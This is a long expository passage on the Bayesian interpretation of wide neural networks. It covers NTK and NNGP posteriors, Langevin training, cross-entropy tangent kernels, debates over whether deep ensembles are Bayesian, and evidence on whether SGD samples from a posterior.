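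$$\Theta(x,X)\big(\Theta(X,X)+\sigma^2I\big)^{-1}\Theta(X,x)=(MU)\,\Lambda\,(MU)^\top+\sigma^2MM^\top.$$

Multiplying a list of targets by $M$ gives the posterior mean at $x$ for those targets. Each column of $MU$ is therefore the prediction of a shifted network trained with an eigenvector's entries as its targets, so computing $MU$ doesn't require the real labels.

One network per eigenvector would be too many for a large dataset, so the method uses only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The user can estimate the second term by training more networks on pure noise, or drop it. Omitting eigenvectors or the second term makes the estimated variance too large.

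In the ReLU example with noise variance 0.1, dropping the noise term raises the variance at a right angle only from 1.952 to 1.954, but nearly doubles it at $x_1$, from 0.095 to 0.186. The shortcut is therefore better for detecting unfamiliar inputs than for giving accurate error bars near the data. It was tested only on a one-dimensional regression problem, where five eigenvector networks without the noise term gave a band that looked similar to the exact one.

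### Noise in the training itself

Random starts are not the only possible source of spread. One can also add noise to every step of training. In the limit of small steps, this gives the Langevin equation

$$dw=-\nabla E(w)\,dt+\sqrt{2T}\,dB,\qquad E(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i\big(f(x_i,w)-y_i\big)^2+\frac{T}{2s^2}\|w\|^2.$$

Here $dB$ is white noise, independent for each weight, and the temperature $T$ sets its strength. The last term of $E$ is weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values.

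To find where this process settles, imagine many copies of the network as a cloud of points in weight space with density $p(w)$. The gradient carries the cloud downhill, producing a flow of $-p\,\nabla E$. The noise spreads it from dense regions to sparse ones, producing a flow of $-T\,\nabla p$. The density stops changing when the two flows cancel, which requires $\nabla\log p=-\nabla E/T$. Therefore

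$$p(w)\;\propto\;e^{-E(w)/T}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac1{2T}\sum_i\big(f(x_i,w)-y_i\big)^2\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|w\|^2}{2s^2}\Big).$$

The first factor is the likelihood for Gaussian noise of variance $T$, and the second is a Gaussian prior of variance $s^2$ on each weight, so the equilibrium is the exact weight posterior at any width. In the one-weight model with $T=s=1$, the equation becomes $dw=-(2w-1)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB$, which settles to the correct posterior, $\mathcal N(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Without the noise term $\sqrt2\,dB$, every run would end at $\tfrac12$.

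Cohen, Malka and Ringel (2020), in *Learning curves for deep neural networks*, carry the result over from weights to functions. Since the likelihood depends only on the function, the equilibrium over functions is the likelihood multiplied by a prior over functions, which is the distribution that the same noisy training would produce with no data. At infinite width this prior is a GP with kernel $K$, so the predictions follow the NNGP posterior with noise variance $T$. (Cohen and colleagues leave the factor of one half out of the loss, so their temperature is twice the noise variance.)

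The weight decay and the noise determine the prior. The variance of the initial weights does not affect the equilibrium, and neither do the layers' learning rates, as long as the noise variance in each layer is proportional to its learning rate. In training without noise, the relative learning rates can determine whether the ensemble is a posterior at all. The weight decay must suit the parameterisation. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (Ringel, Rubin and colleagues, 2025) varies the weight decay between layers so that $s^2$ is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit. With standard Gaussian weights and the scaling in front of the sum, $s=1$ has the same effect.

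The Langevin Monte Carlo that Hron and colleagues used is based on this process, and the usual difficulty is running it long enough to reach equilibrium. Cohen and colleagues consider it unrealistic for every property of the weights to do so, but expect averages of the network's outputs to reach equilibrium sooner. Ringel and colleagues report good experimental support for this, with the outputs settling about as fast as the loss.

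### From the NTK solution to the NNGP posterior

That observation cannot hold at every temperature. Avidan, Li and Sompolinsky (2023), in *Connecting NTK and NNGP*, solved the infinite-width dynamics and found that training has two phases when $T$ is small. At first the loss is much larger than the noise and weight decay, so the network follows ordinary gradient descent to the NTK solution, where the training error is close to zero. The weights then keep moving among settings that fit the data, and over a time of order $s^2/T$ the predictions change to those of the NNGP posterior. In the ReLU example with $s=1$ and $T=0.01$, fitting the label takes a time of about 1, and losing the influence of the starting weights takes about 100. A low, steady training error therefore does not show that the network has reached the posterior.

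Avidan and colleagues describe both phases with one time-dependent kernel. For simplicity, let the initial weights and the prior both have variance 1. The kernel for a time lag $\tau$ is then

$$G_\tau(x,x')=e^{-T\tau}\,\mathbb E\big[\nabla_wf_t(x)\cdot\nabla_wf_{t-\tau}(x')\big],$$

where the average is over weights that move only because of noise and weight decay. It measures how much a correction made at $x'$ a time $\tau$ ago still affects the output at $x$. The effect fades because weight decay shrinks the old correction and because the network's gradients have since changed. The mean prediction adds up all past corrections:

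$$\bar f_t(x)=\int_0^tG_{t-t'}(x,X)\,\big(y-\bar f_{t'}(X)\big)\,dt'.$$

At lag zero, $G$ is the tangent kernel $\Theta$. In the first phase no correction has had time to fade, so the equation reduces to the one for ordinary gradient descent. At equilibrium the residual $r=y-\bar f(X)$ is constant, so only the total effect of past corrections matters. Avidan and colleagues prove that the integral of $G_\tau$ over all lags is $K/T$, so $\bar f=K(x,X)\,r/T$. Solving for $\bar f$ gives the NNGP posterior mean.

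The ReLU example shows how one kernel replaces the other. Between $x_1$ and an input perpendicular to it, $G$ starts at 0.318 and decays as $e^{-T\tau}$, so its integral is $0.318/T$. Between $x_1$ and itself, $G$ starts at 2 but decays faster, and its integral is only $1/T$. With a target of 1 and small $T$, the mean prediction for the perpendicular input therefore rises from $0.318/2=0.159$ after the first phase to $0.318/1=0.318$ at equilibrium.

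Reaching the posterior doesn't always improve predictions. Avidan and colleagues solved their equations numerically for classifying two classes of CIFAR-10 images. For a network with sigmoid-shaped units, small initial weights and a prior with large variance, the second phase raised the accuracy of the mean prediction by 10%. With large initial weights and a small prior variance, the accuracy was 12% better after the first phase than at equilibrium. Small weights make such a network almost linear, which hurt accuracy on this task, so the difference may depend more on which phase had the larger weights than on whether the result was Bayesian. With ReLU units, the variances do not affect the mean prediction at the end of either phase, but the error can rise and fall in between.

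### Cross-entropy and the tangent kernel

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that the softmax gives to the correct class. This loss approaches zero only as the outputs go to infinity. The weights therefore never settle near their starting values and the tangent kernel can diverge, which is a problem for the infinite-width theory.

*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions under which the kernel nevertheless stays constant. The first is that training penalises distance from the starting weights, as with noisy labels. The second needs no penalty but requires every class to have a positive target probability, as when label smoothing replaces targets of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. In both cases the loss has a minimum at finite outputs.

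Liu and colleagues showed that applying a nonlinear function, such as softmax, to the final output prevents the kernel from staying constant. Plenk and colleagues avoid this by treating the softmax as part of the loss and using the kernel of the outputs before it, which does stay constant. In an experiment with three classes, the kernel before the softmax stayed constant while the kernel after it changed.

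They also trained a four-layer network to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. With ordinary labels and no penalty, the kernel diverged. Label smoothing made it converge, but to values noticeably different from its initial ones. A penalty with $\beta=0.01$ kept it almost constant, even at a fairly small width. This difference is consistent with the theory, because the width needed with smoothed labels can be very large.

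### Most probable functions under different priors

Even with a constant kernel, the trained function has no closed form under cross-entropy. For the loss $C$ as a function of the training outputs, the end of penalised training satisfies

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)-\frac1\beta\,\Theta(x,X)\,\nabla C\big(f_\infty(X)\big).$$

One first solves this equation numerically at the training inputs, and its right-hand side then gives the output at any other input. Repeating this for random draws of $f_0$ from the GP with kernel $K$ gives samples from the infinite-width ensemble without training any networks. Plenk and colleagues found that such samples closely matched an ensemble of separately trained wide networks.

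Suppose the label at $x_1$ in the ReLU example is "positive", with $\beta=1$. Since $\Theta(x_1,x_1)=2$, the final output $z$ at $x_1$ satisfies $z=f_0(x_1)+2/(1+e^z)$. The network that started at $-1$ ends at exactly 0, so it gives the positive class a probability of one half despite the label. A network that started at 0 ends at 0.675, a probability of 0.66.

Plenk and colleagues show that the penalised loss is, up to a constant, the negative log posterior density of a model with a softmax likelihood and a GP prior with kernel $\Theta$ and mean $f_0$. (If $\beta$ is not 1, the functions and the likelihood need rescaling.) Each trained network is therefore the most probable function in such a model. But the prior mean is the network's own random initialisation, so each member of the ensemble has a different prior, and the ensemble does not describe the posterior uncertainty under any one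 of them.

To compare the ensemble's spread with that of a posterior, Plenk and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its most probable point and matches the curvature of the log density there. They also approximated the ensemble with a Gaussian by linearising the gradient of the loss around the same point. The two approximations have the same mean, but the ensemble's variance is never larger than the Laplace variance. The table gives the variances for the example, including that of the exact NTK posterior, which is easy to compute numerically for one label.

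| Distribution | At $x_1$ | 90° from $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, approximate | 0.478 | 0.971 |
| Ensemble if the starts had kernel $\Theta$, approximate | 0.955 | 1.974 |
| Laplace approximation to the NTK posterior | 1.382 | 1.984 |
| Exact NTK posterior | 1.473 | 1.987 |

The first and second rows differ because of the mismatch between $K$ and $\Theta$. The second and third differ because every network trains on the same label, as in regression with a penalty but no noisy targets. The two effects are about equally large at $x_1$, but for an input at a right angle to $x_1$, nearly all the missing variance comes from the kernel mismatch.

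For regression, noisy targets and the added random function correct both effects exactly. The argument requires a linear Gaussian model, so it does not extend to class labels. Langevin training does extend to them, because the derivation of its equilibrium does not depend on the form of the loss. With cross-entropy summed over the training set and $T=1$, the factor $e^{-C/T}$ is exactly the softmax likelihood, and the equilibrium is the posterior over the classifier's weights. At infinite width, the classifier's predictions follow the non-Gaussian NNGP posterior. At any other temperature, the likelihood is raised to the power $1/T$, and the equilibrium is not the softmax model's posterior.

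## Whether trained ensembles count as Bayesian

Most people who use deep ensembles add neither the noisy targets nor the random functions that would turn their networks into posterior samples. Researchers disagree about whether to call these ordinary ensembles Bayesian. The disagreement is partly about terminology and partly about how close an ensemble's predictions come to those of a posterior.

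### Two distributions with one name

Lee and colleagues called the trained-ensemble distribution the NTK-GP, which is literally correct because the trained networks do follow a GP. Bobby He and colleagues objected to the name, arguing that GPs in machine learning are "synonymous with probabilistic inference" and that this distribution generally has no connection with inference. They instead used the name NTKGP for the posterior with prior kernel $\Theta$.

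A missing hyphen is easy to overlook, and later papers have not kept the distinction. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, for example, write NTK-GP for the GP with prior kernel $\Theta$, so the same label now refers to two distributions. Without observation noise, the two have the same mean, so the confusion doesn't affect point predictions. But in the ReLU example at a right angle, "the NTK-GP variance" could be either 0.924 or 1.949. Readers can tell which distribution a paper means from its variance formula, since $K$ appears only in the trained ensemble's.

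The objection is fair about what readers will assume. Someone who sees error bars from a "GP" will usually think they show posterior uncertainty, but the trained ensemble's error bars do not.

### The case for calling ensembles approximately Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative, and many researchers took the ensembles' success as evidence that Bayesian methods work badly in deep learning. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argued instead, in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, that ensembles approximate the posterior predictive, often better than methods called Bayesian, so their success is evidence for Bayesian averaging.

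Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, asked researchers to stop calling ensembles "non-Bayesian". Nobody can compute the exact posterior predictive of a deep network, so every practical method departs from it. Wilson and Izmailov therefore place methods on a spectrum by how closely they match the exact posterior predictive, instead of dividing them into Bayesian and non-Bayesian.

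Wilson and Izmailov explain why ensembles do well on this spectrum by starting from the predictive integral, which averages predictions over the weight posterior. In practice, one can evaluate perhaps 10 to 100 settings of the weights. Settings from the same basin of attraction (a region of weight space from which training leads to the same solution) tend to give similar functions, so a second one adds little to the average. Separate training runs usually end in different basins and give different functions. They argue that with so few evaluations, one would not even want exact posterior samples, because some would be redundant.

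Wilson and Izmailov also answer several standard objections to counting deep ensembles as Bayesian. One is that ensembles combine models, whereas Bayesian averaging assumes that a single setting of the weights is correct and averages only because the data have not yet identified it. The Bayesian average therefore narrows to one model as data accumulate. They reply that deep ensembles narrow in the same way, but that Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units when making predictions, does not, even though it is usually considered Bayesian.

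Another objection is that ensembles have no prior. Wilson and Izmailov reply that each member maximises the posterior density, and that the usual penalty on large weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior. This reply depends on the posterior having many separate peaks. In the one-weight model from the first section, every penalised run ends at $\tfrac12$, so the ensemble has zero variance, while the posterior has variance $\tfrac12$. Wilson and Izmailov concede that ensembles are often a silly approximation when the posterior has one peak, but point out that the posteriors of neural networks have many peaks.

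In the infinite-width analysis, however, the networks train without a penalty, so only the distribution of the starting weights could serve as a prior.

### Comparisons with long Monte Carlo runs

If methods lie on a spectrum, we can place each one by measuring its distance from the true posterior predictive. The usual reference is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an MCMC method that uses the gradient of the log posterior to move far between samples. Given enough time, its samples come from the exact posterior.

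Wilson and Izmailov tried this on a small regression problem with clusters of data separated by gaps. They compared an ensemble of 50 networks and factorised variational inference with a reference built from HMC samples. The reference combined 10 chains of 500 samples each, according to the essay, though the 2020 paper gives 200 chains. The ensemble's error bars widened in the gaps much as the reference's did, while the variational method was extremely overconfident there. The ensemble's distance from the reference shrank quickly as they added networks. Taking more samples from the variational approximation made almost no difference, because all the samples came from one basin.

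In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) made the comparison at a much larger scale. They ran HMC on a 20-layer residual network with 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, using 512 specialised processors. Three chains gave 720 samples in total and took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They then measured agreement, which is how often two methods choose the same class for a test image. The test images came from CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 16 kinds of artificial corruption at five intensities.

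Averaged over the corruptions, ensembles agreed with HMC much more often than factorised variational inference did. They matched HMC about as well as stochastic-gradient MCMC, a family of methods that adds noise to training and computes gradients on small random batches. This supports the claim that the usual labels are misleading. But Izmailov and colleagues also conclude that ensembles and HMC give distinct predictive distributions. Factorised variational inference is also a weak baseline, since Coker and colleagues proved that its predictions in wide networks can be completely unaffected by the data.

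The same experiments complicate the argument that the success of ensembles is evidence for Bayesian averaging. On clean images, HMC was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks and had a better log-likelihood. On corrupted images, HMC was the worst method tested, and even a single trained network did better when the corruption was severe. The ensembles' advantage on corrupted images must therefore come from how they differ from this posterior. Wilson and Izmailov accept that a closer approximation to the posterior can make predictions worse when the test data differ from the training data.

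The reference is least reliable on the corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues checked whether separate chains had reached the same distribution by comparing the variance between chains with the variance within each. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on clean CIFAR-10 images passed the usual threshold, but some individual weights clearly failed. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reports that the chains agreed with one another on 90% of the clean test images but on less than 60% in some corrupted sets. Their accuracy differed by up to 8% on certain corruptions. If the chains disagree that much, an ensemble's agreement with them is only a rough measure of its distance from the posterior.

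Other methods can also approximate the posterior more closely than ordinary ensembles do with similar compute. In *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022), ensembles of 50 networks with Monte Carlo dropout matched the HMC predictions on CIFAR more accurately than ordinary ensembles of the same size. This fits the idea of a spectrum, since a method can move closer to the posterior without changing category.

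### What adding more networks cannot fix

At infinite width, adding networks brings an ensemble closer to the trained-ensemble distribution, which generally isn't a posterior. Wilson and Izmailov accept the general objection that ensembles don't converge to the posterior as members are added, but reply that the same is true of the Laplace approximation and almost every variational method. If convergence were the criterion, only MCMC would count as Bayesian, and in deep learning people usually run biased versions of it and keep only a few samples.

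The strength of this reply depends on the size of the ensemble. In the ReLU example with a target of 1, for an input at a right angle to the training input, the trained networks have a mean prediction of 0.159, while the NNGP posterior mean is 0.318. The average of a few networks also has random error, which shrinks as the ensemble grows. The table gives the root-mean-square distance between such an average and the NNGP posterior mean, calculated from the infinite-width formulas.

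| Number of networks | Ordinary training | Exact posterior draws |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.458 | 0.424 |
| 50 | 0.209 | 0.134 |
| 1,000 | 0.162 | 0.030 |
| Unlimited | 0.159 | 0 |

With five networks, exact posterior draws would reduce the error by only about 8%, so the failure to converge hardly matters. Beyond about 37 networks, the systematic error exceeds the random error, and training more networks brings little improvement.

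The reply succeeds for ensembles of the usual size, since people readily call the Laplace approximation Bayesian even though it does not converge either. But the reply also assumes that nobody can do exact inference in deep networks, which is false at infinite width. The NNGP posterior has an exact formula in that limit, and Wilson and Izmailov themselves make an exception for GP regression. Training only the last layer, or adding the random function of He and colleagues, also gives exact posterior draws with little extra computation.

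The Laplace approximation and variational inference also differ from the infinite-width ensemble because they start from a stated prior and likelihood, which determine the posterior they approximate. The ensemble has the same mean as the NTK posterior, but in the ReLU example its variance is much closer to the NNGP posterior's. Calling the ensemble "approximately Bayesian" is therefore informative only if one also says which posterior it approximates and how large the error is.

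### A fixed prior that drops out

*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) presents ensembles as an approximate Bayesian method and states the assumptions this requires. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) derives ensembles and Bayesian inference from one optimisation problem and concludes that ordinary ensembles are not Bayesian.

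Their problem is to choose a distribution $Q$ over the weights that minimises

$$\int \ell(w)\,dQ(w)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P),$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss and $P$ is a prior fixed before seeing the data. If $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood and $\lambda=1$, this is variational inference with no restriction on $Q$, so the solution is the exact weight posterior.

Setting $\lambda=0$ removes the prior. Gradient descent on $Q$ then moves each point of the distribution downhill on $\ell$ independently of the others, as in an ordinary ensemble. Wild and colleagues prove that, if the loss has countably many local minima, the share of networks that end at each minimum equals the probability that a random start falls in its basin.

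A model with one weight shows how these shares can differ from posterior probabilities. Let the output be $f(w)=(w+1)(w-2)$, with a standard Gaussian prior on $w$ and an observed output of 0. Both $w=-1$ and $w=2$ fit the observation exactly, and the boundary between their basins is at $w=\tfrac12$. If the starting weights are drawn from the prior, 69% of the training runs end at $-1$ and 31% at $2$. For very small observation noise, the posterior probabilities of the two solutions are 82% and 18%. These depend on the prior density at each solution, because the loss is equally curved at both.

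Networks used in practice generally have connected sets of minima, which the theorem does not cover. Wild and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that the final distribution still depends on the distribution of starting weights. They conclude that an ordinary ensemble is not Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

Restoring the KL term with $\lambda=1$ gives Langevin training, whose equilibrium is the exact posterior. Wild and colleagues therefore propose training many networks this way and keeping the end point of each run. They also tried a version in which the networks repel one another.

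On eight standard regression datasets, the ordinary ensemble had the best log-likelihood on three, the Langevin ensemble on three others and the repelling version on two. Wild and colleagues attribute the lack of a consistent winner to the small number of networks compared with the number of minima. Each network settles in one basin and almost never leaves, so the noise only moves it around near the bottom. They illustrated this with 20 runs on a loss with 2,000 minima, where the three methods ended in the same basins and 16 of the runs each had a basin to themselves. A method whose limit is the exact posterior may therefore have no advantage in practice, as Wilson and Izmailov would expect.

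### A prior learned from the data

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reach the opposite conclusion by letting the prior depend on the data. Empirical Bayes uses the prior that gives the observed data the highest marginal likelihood. Usually the choice is limited to a few settings, such as the variance of a Gaussian, but here the prior can be any distribution over the weights.

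The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so it is highest when the prior puts all its probability on weights that maximise the likelihood. An ensemble of networks trained to that maximum defines such a prior, with equal probability on each network. Every network in the ensemble has the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior, and averaging the networks' predictions is exact Bayesian averaging.

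The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion applies to far more than ensembles. In the example with $f(w)=(w+1)(w-2)$, any division of probability between $-1$ and $2$ is an optimal prior and equals its own posterior. This includes both the ensemble's split of 69% and 31% and a split with 100% on one solution, which corresponds to a single trained network. The argument therefore cannot explain why an ensemble has better error bars than one of its members. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that it provides no way to choose among the optimal priors, and that such strong priors arguably "trivialize Bayesian inference".

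The prior also changes with the data. If the observed output were 4 instead of 0, the solutions would be $-2$ and $3$, and the new prior would give no probability to either of the old solutions. A strictly Bayesian rule uses the same prior for every dataset, so this argument does not show that the ensemble is one. The result also cannot serve as a state of belief to update, because conditioning on new data can only change the weights given to the existing networks, while retraining replaces both the networks and the prior.

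Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues correctly see no contradiction with the work of Wild and colleagues, because they treat the prior as learned from the data, whereas Wild and colleagues fix it in advance. The two groups agree about what ensembles do but differ over whether a prior chosen after seeing the data counts as a prior.

### A test on a problem from physics

*Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali, 2026) bears on whether the distinction matters in practice. They compared GPs, network ensembles and tangent kernels on the task of recovering a function that describes how quarks share a proton's momentum, using 248 simulated measurements with realistic, correlated errors. They generated the measurements from a known function, so they could compare each method's actual error with its predicted uncertainty.

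Their measure, the normalised bias, is the size of the error relative to the predicted uncertainty, accounting for how errors at different points vary together. It should be around 1, and a much larger value means the error bars are too narrow.

| Method | Normalised bias |
|---|---|
| Ensemble trained on one noisy dataset | 2.84 |
| Ensemble with separate noise added to each network's data | 0.74 |
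| GP with a squared-exponential kernel | 1.08 |
| GP with a network's tangent kernel before training | 9.51 |
| GP with the same network's tangent kernel after training | 0.67 |

The ensemble trained on one dataset was overconfident because the spread of its predictions does not include measurement error. Training each network on its own noisy copy of the data corrected this, which is consistent with the recipe of Osband and colleagues. The corrected ensemble is still not an exact posterior, but it passed the test, as did most of the GPs.

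The worst result came from a method that does condition on the data by Bayes' rule. Its prior used the tangent kernel of a network at its random starting weights, with the untrained network's output as the mean. This prior suited the problem poorly, and exact conditioning did not make up for it. Taking the kernel and mean from the trained network instead gave error bars that were slightly too wide. But that prior already depends on the measurements, and Elmer and colleagues then conditioned on the same measurements again, so the result is not strictly Bayesian.

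On this problem, including measurement error and having a suitable prior mattered much more than whether the method formally gave a posterior. But the test could not have detected a small difference, because it used one simulated dataset and, depending on the method, between 4 and 19 independent directions accounted for nearly all the predicted uncertainty. The corrected ensemble had seven such directions, so any value between 0.49 and 1.51 is compatible with correct error bars. The networks also had only 32 units per layer, so the infinite-width formulas may not describe them.

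The differences were larger where there were no measurements. The GPs' error bars shrank to zero at small momentum fractions and missed the true function, because Elmer and colleagues had built an assumption about its shape into the prior. The ensemble with separate noisy data had much wider error bars there, which contained the true function. It relied on a similar assumption, and changing that assumption changed its predictions considerably.

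None of these tests involved choosing the next measurement, a task where a posterior has a clearer advantage. *AdaptNTK* (Ananth and Yue, 2026) studied that problem for networks that predict molecular energies and the forces on atoms. Each new training example requires a computationally intensive quantum-mechanical calculation, so the program should choose the examples that reduce its uncertainty the most. The method uses the posterior variance of a GP whose kernel is the trained network's tangent kernel. Unlike the trained ensemble's variance, this variance can never rise when the program adds an example. Updating it requires neither the example's label nor retraining, so the program can select a whole batch without choosing several nearly identical molecules.

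On held-out molecules, the method's uncertainties had an average rank correlation of 0.68 with the force errors, the highest of the methods compared. When Ananth and Yue used it to choose training examples, it gave the lowest force errors on both of their benchmarks, and on one of them each round took less than half as long as with an ensemble. That ensemble had only three networks, though, so its variance estimates were very noisy.

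## Whether gradient descent samples from a Bayesian posterior

Wilson and Izmailov defend deep ensembles on the grounds that their averaged predictions come close to a posterior's. A stronger claim is that training a single network produces a given function about as often as sampling from the posterior would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this claim for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of the training data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, they answered "well, almost".

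They wanted to explain why large networks predict well on new data. Such networks can fit even randomly labelled images, so they can also represent an enormous number of functions that fit the training data but fail on other data. Gradient descent may avoid these bad functions, or most of the weight settings that fit the training data may compute good functions, so that almost any method of finding one would work. The second explanation is enough if training reaches each function about as often as random sampling does.

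### Two probabilities for one function

Two trained networks never agree exactly on all possible images. Mingard and colleagues therefore define a function by the labels it gives to a small test set, usually 100 images in two classes. The definition doesn't use the true labels of these images. This leaves $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions for networks that fit all the training data.

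The first probability, $P_{\rm SGD}(f\mid S)$, is the chance that training on the dataset $S$ ends at the function $f$. To estimate it, Mingard and colleagues drew random starting weights, trained until the network first classified every training example correctly, and recorded the labels it gave the test images. They repeated this between 10,000 and a million times and counted how often each function appeared.

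The second, $P_{\rm B}(f\mid S)$, involves no training. Draw all the weights at random, keep the draw only if the network classifies every training example correctly, and count how often the kept networks compute $f$. This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of 1 for functions that fit the data and 0 for the rest. For a function that fits,

$$P_{\rm B}(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that a random network computes $f$, and $P(S)$ is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Since $P(S)$ is the same for all of them, their relative odds are those of the prior.

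With 10,000 training images, almost no random draw would fit every label, so they estimated $P_{\rm B}$ with an NNGP. For comparison with networks trained on squared error, they gave the two classes the targets $-1$ and $1$, conditioned the NNGP on these targets with the regression formulas, drew outputs for the test images, and labelled each image by the sign of its output. For comparison with networks trained on cross-entropy, they kept the likelihood of 0 or 1. The resulting posterior has no exact formula, so they approximated it with expectation propagation, which they warn makes these estimates less accurate.

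The regression estimate differs from the quantity in the definition because it requires outputs near $\pm1$, not just the right sign. The rule for stopping training also matters. Both effects appear in the ReLU example where the only training label is "positive", at $x_1$. The table gives the infinite-width probability that an input at a right angle to $x_1$ also gets a positive label.

| Procedure | Probability |
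|---|---|
| Draw random weights, keep them if the sign at $x_1$ is right | 0.60 |
| Condition the NNGP on an output of 1 at $x_1$ | 0.63 |
| Train all layers until the output at $x_1$ is 1 | 0.57 |
| Train all layers until the sign at $x_1$ is right | 0.53 |

The last figure is low because half the networks start with the right sign and never train, while the others stop as soon as their output at $x_1$ passes zero. The main experiment compares the second procedure with the fourth. These differences are small next to the range of probabilities that interested Mingard and colleagues, which spans dozens of powers of ten.

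### How closely the probabilities agreed

In the main experiment, networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to tell odd from even MNIST digits. Mingard and colleagues compared a million networks trained by SGD on squared error with a million NNGP draws. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the SGD sample and 99.96% of the NNGP sample. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under either method. The two estimates of such a function's probability usually differed by less than a factor of ten, whereas the average probability over all functions that fit the training data is about $10^{-30}$. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the NNGP.

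They found strong correlations for other networks and datasets too. Most of these runs used Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight.

| Network | Task | Training / test examples | Average error after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Two groups of clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | 10,000 / 100 | 2.11% |
| Convolutional | Same | 10,000 / 100 | 2.25% |
| Convolutional with max-pooling | Same | 10,000 / 100 | 1.96% |
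| LSTM, a network for sequences | Positive or negative film reviews (IMDb) | 45,000 / 50 | 4.28% |
| Fully connected | Ionosphere measurements | 301 / 50 | 4.59% |

Max-pooling keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image. Adding it raised the probability of the most accurate function under both training and the NNGP, as one would expect if the architecture is what favours good functions. Training and the NNGP also agreed more closely as the number of MNIST training images rose from 1,000 to 20,000.

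The agreement between the NNGP and the trained networks broke down when 20% of the MNIST training labels were replaced with random ones. The average error was 5.80% for the NNGP and 13.4% for the trained networks. The functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the NNGP's probability, but only 24.3% of the trained networks'. So about three quarters of the training runs ended at functions that never appeared among the NNGP draws.

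Mingard and colleagues have a plausible explanation. With clean labels, a few functions occupy a far larger share of weight space than the rest, so training tends to find them regardless of the optimiser's biases. Noisy labels make the shares more equal, so the details of training matter. If so, gradient descent resembles a posterior sampler only when the prior strongly favours a few of the functions that fit the data. They acknowledge that the optimiser may also matter more on tasks with higher error rates than the ones they studied.

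The details of training had some effect even with clean labels. On MNIST with cross-entropy and Adam, the average error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 images to 2.67% with batches of 512. The posterior does not depend on the batch size, so this difference comes entirely from training. Mingard and colleagues allow for such effects in the 2021 journal version and call the posterior the "first order determinant" of what SGD finds. They think the posterior explains why networks generalise at all, while the optimiser and its settings explain smaller differences in accuracy.

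Critics have pointed out that the evidence consists mostly of plots, with no overall measure of fit, and that some of the plots show clear departures from equality. They have also argued that the similarity is unsurprising on test images that resemble the training images. This second criticism has some merit, because any two methods that label 98% of the images correctly will give high probability to the function with no errors and to those with one or two errors on the hardest images. But it doesn't explain why the NNGP remained accurate with label noise when the trained networks did not.

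### The remark about the tangent kernel

Mingard and colleagues write in their review of earlier work that one can use the NTK to prove that "GD samples from the Bayesian posterior in a sample-then-optimise fashion". Taken alone, this statement contradicts Lee and colleagues' observation that training all the layers does not give samples from any posterior.

The review bases the remark on a result by Matthews and colleagues about linear regression with Gaussian starting weights. This result does not carry over directly to an infinitely wide network, even though the network trains like its linearisation, which is also a linear model. In linear regression, the features are fixed before the weights are drawn, and the starting function is the sum of the features multiplied by those weights. The linearised network's features are its gradients at the starting weights, so they depend on the weights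 drawn. In the ReLU example, multiplying these gradients by the starting weights and summing gives $2f_0$ instead of the network's starting function $f_0$, because each of the two layers contributes $f_0$.

This mismatch does not arise when only the last layer is trained, so the remark is correct in that case, as Lee and colleagues had already noted. When all the layers are trained, the remark is wrong unless the two kernels are proportional or one changes the random initialization as He and colleagues do.

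The remark is one of several pieces of background evidence, and the experiments do not use it, so little else in the paper depends on it. One experiment counts against it. Mingard and colleagues drew ten million functions using the NTK for the MNIST task and compared them with the other samples. The NTK sample lacked functions that made up 22.5% of the NNGP's probability and 34.2% of SGD's. If training in the NTK limit gave draws from the NNGP posterior, samples this large should have matched much better.

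Oddly, the trained networks resembled the NNGP, which involves no training, more than they resembled the NTK, which is supposed to describe training. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the NTK's infinitely small learning rate may be responsible. Whatever the cause, infinite-width training theory cannot explain the close match between SGD and the NNGP.

### Whether "Bayesian" is the right word

Some readers accept the experiments but think the word "Bayesian" is misleading, because it may lead people to expect a network to weigh hypotheses or report calibrated uncertainty. The finding is more modest and can be stated without mentioning Bayes: functions that generalise well occupy large volumes of weight space, and SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume. One of Mingard's co-authors has granted that the word could be mildly misleading and says he originally wanted to use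 geometric language instead.

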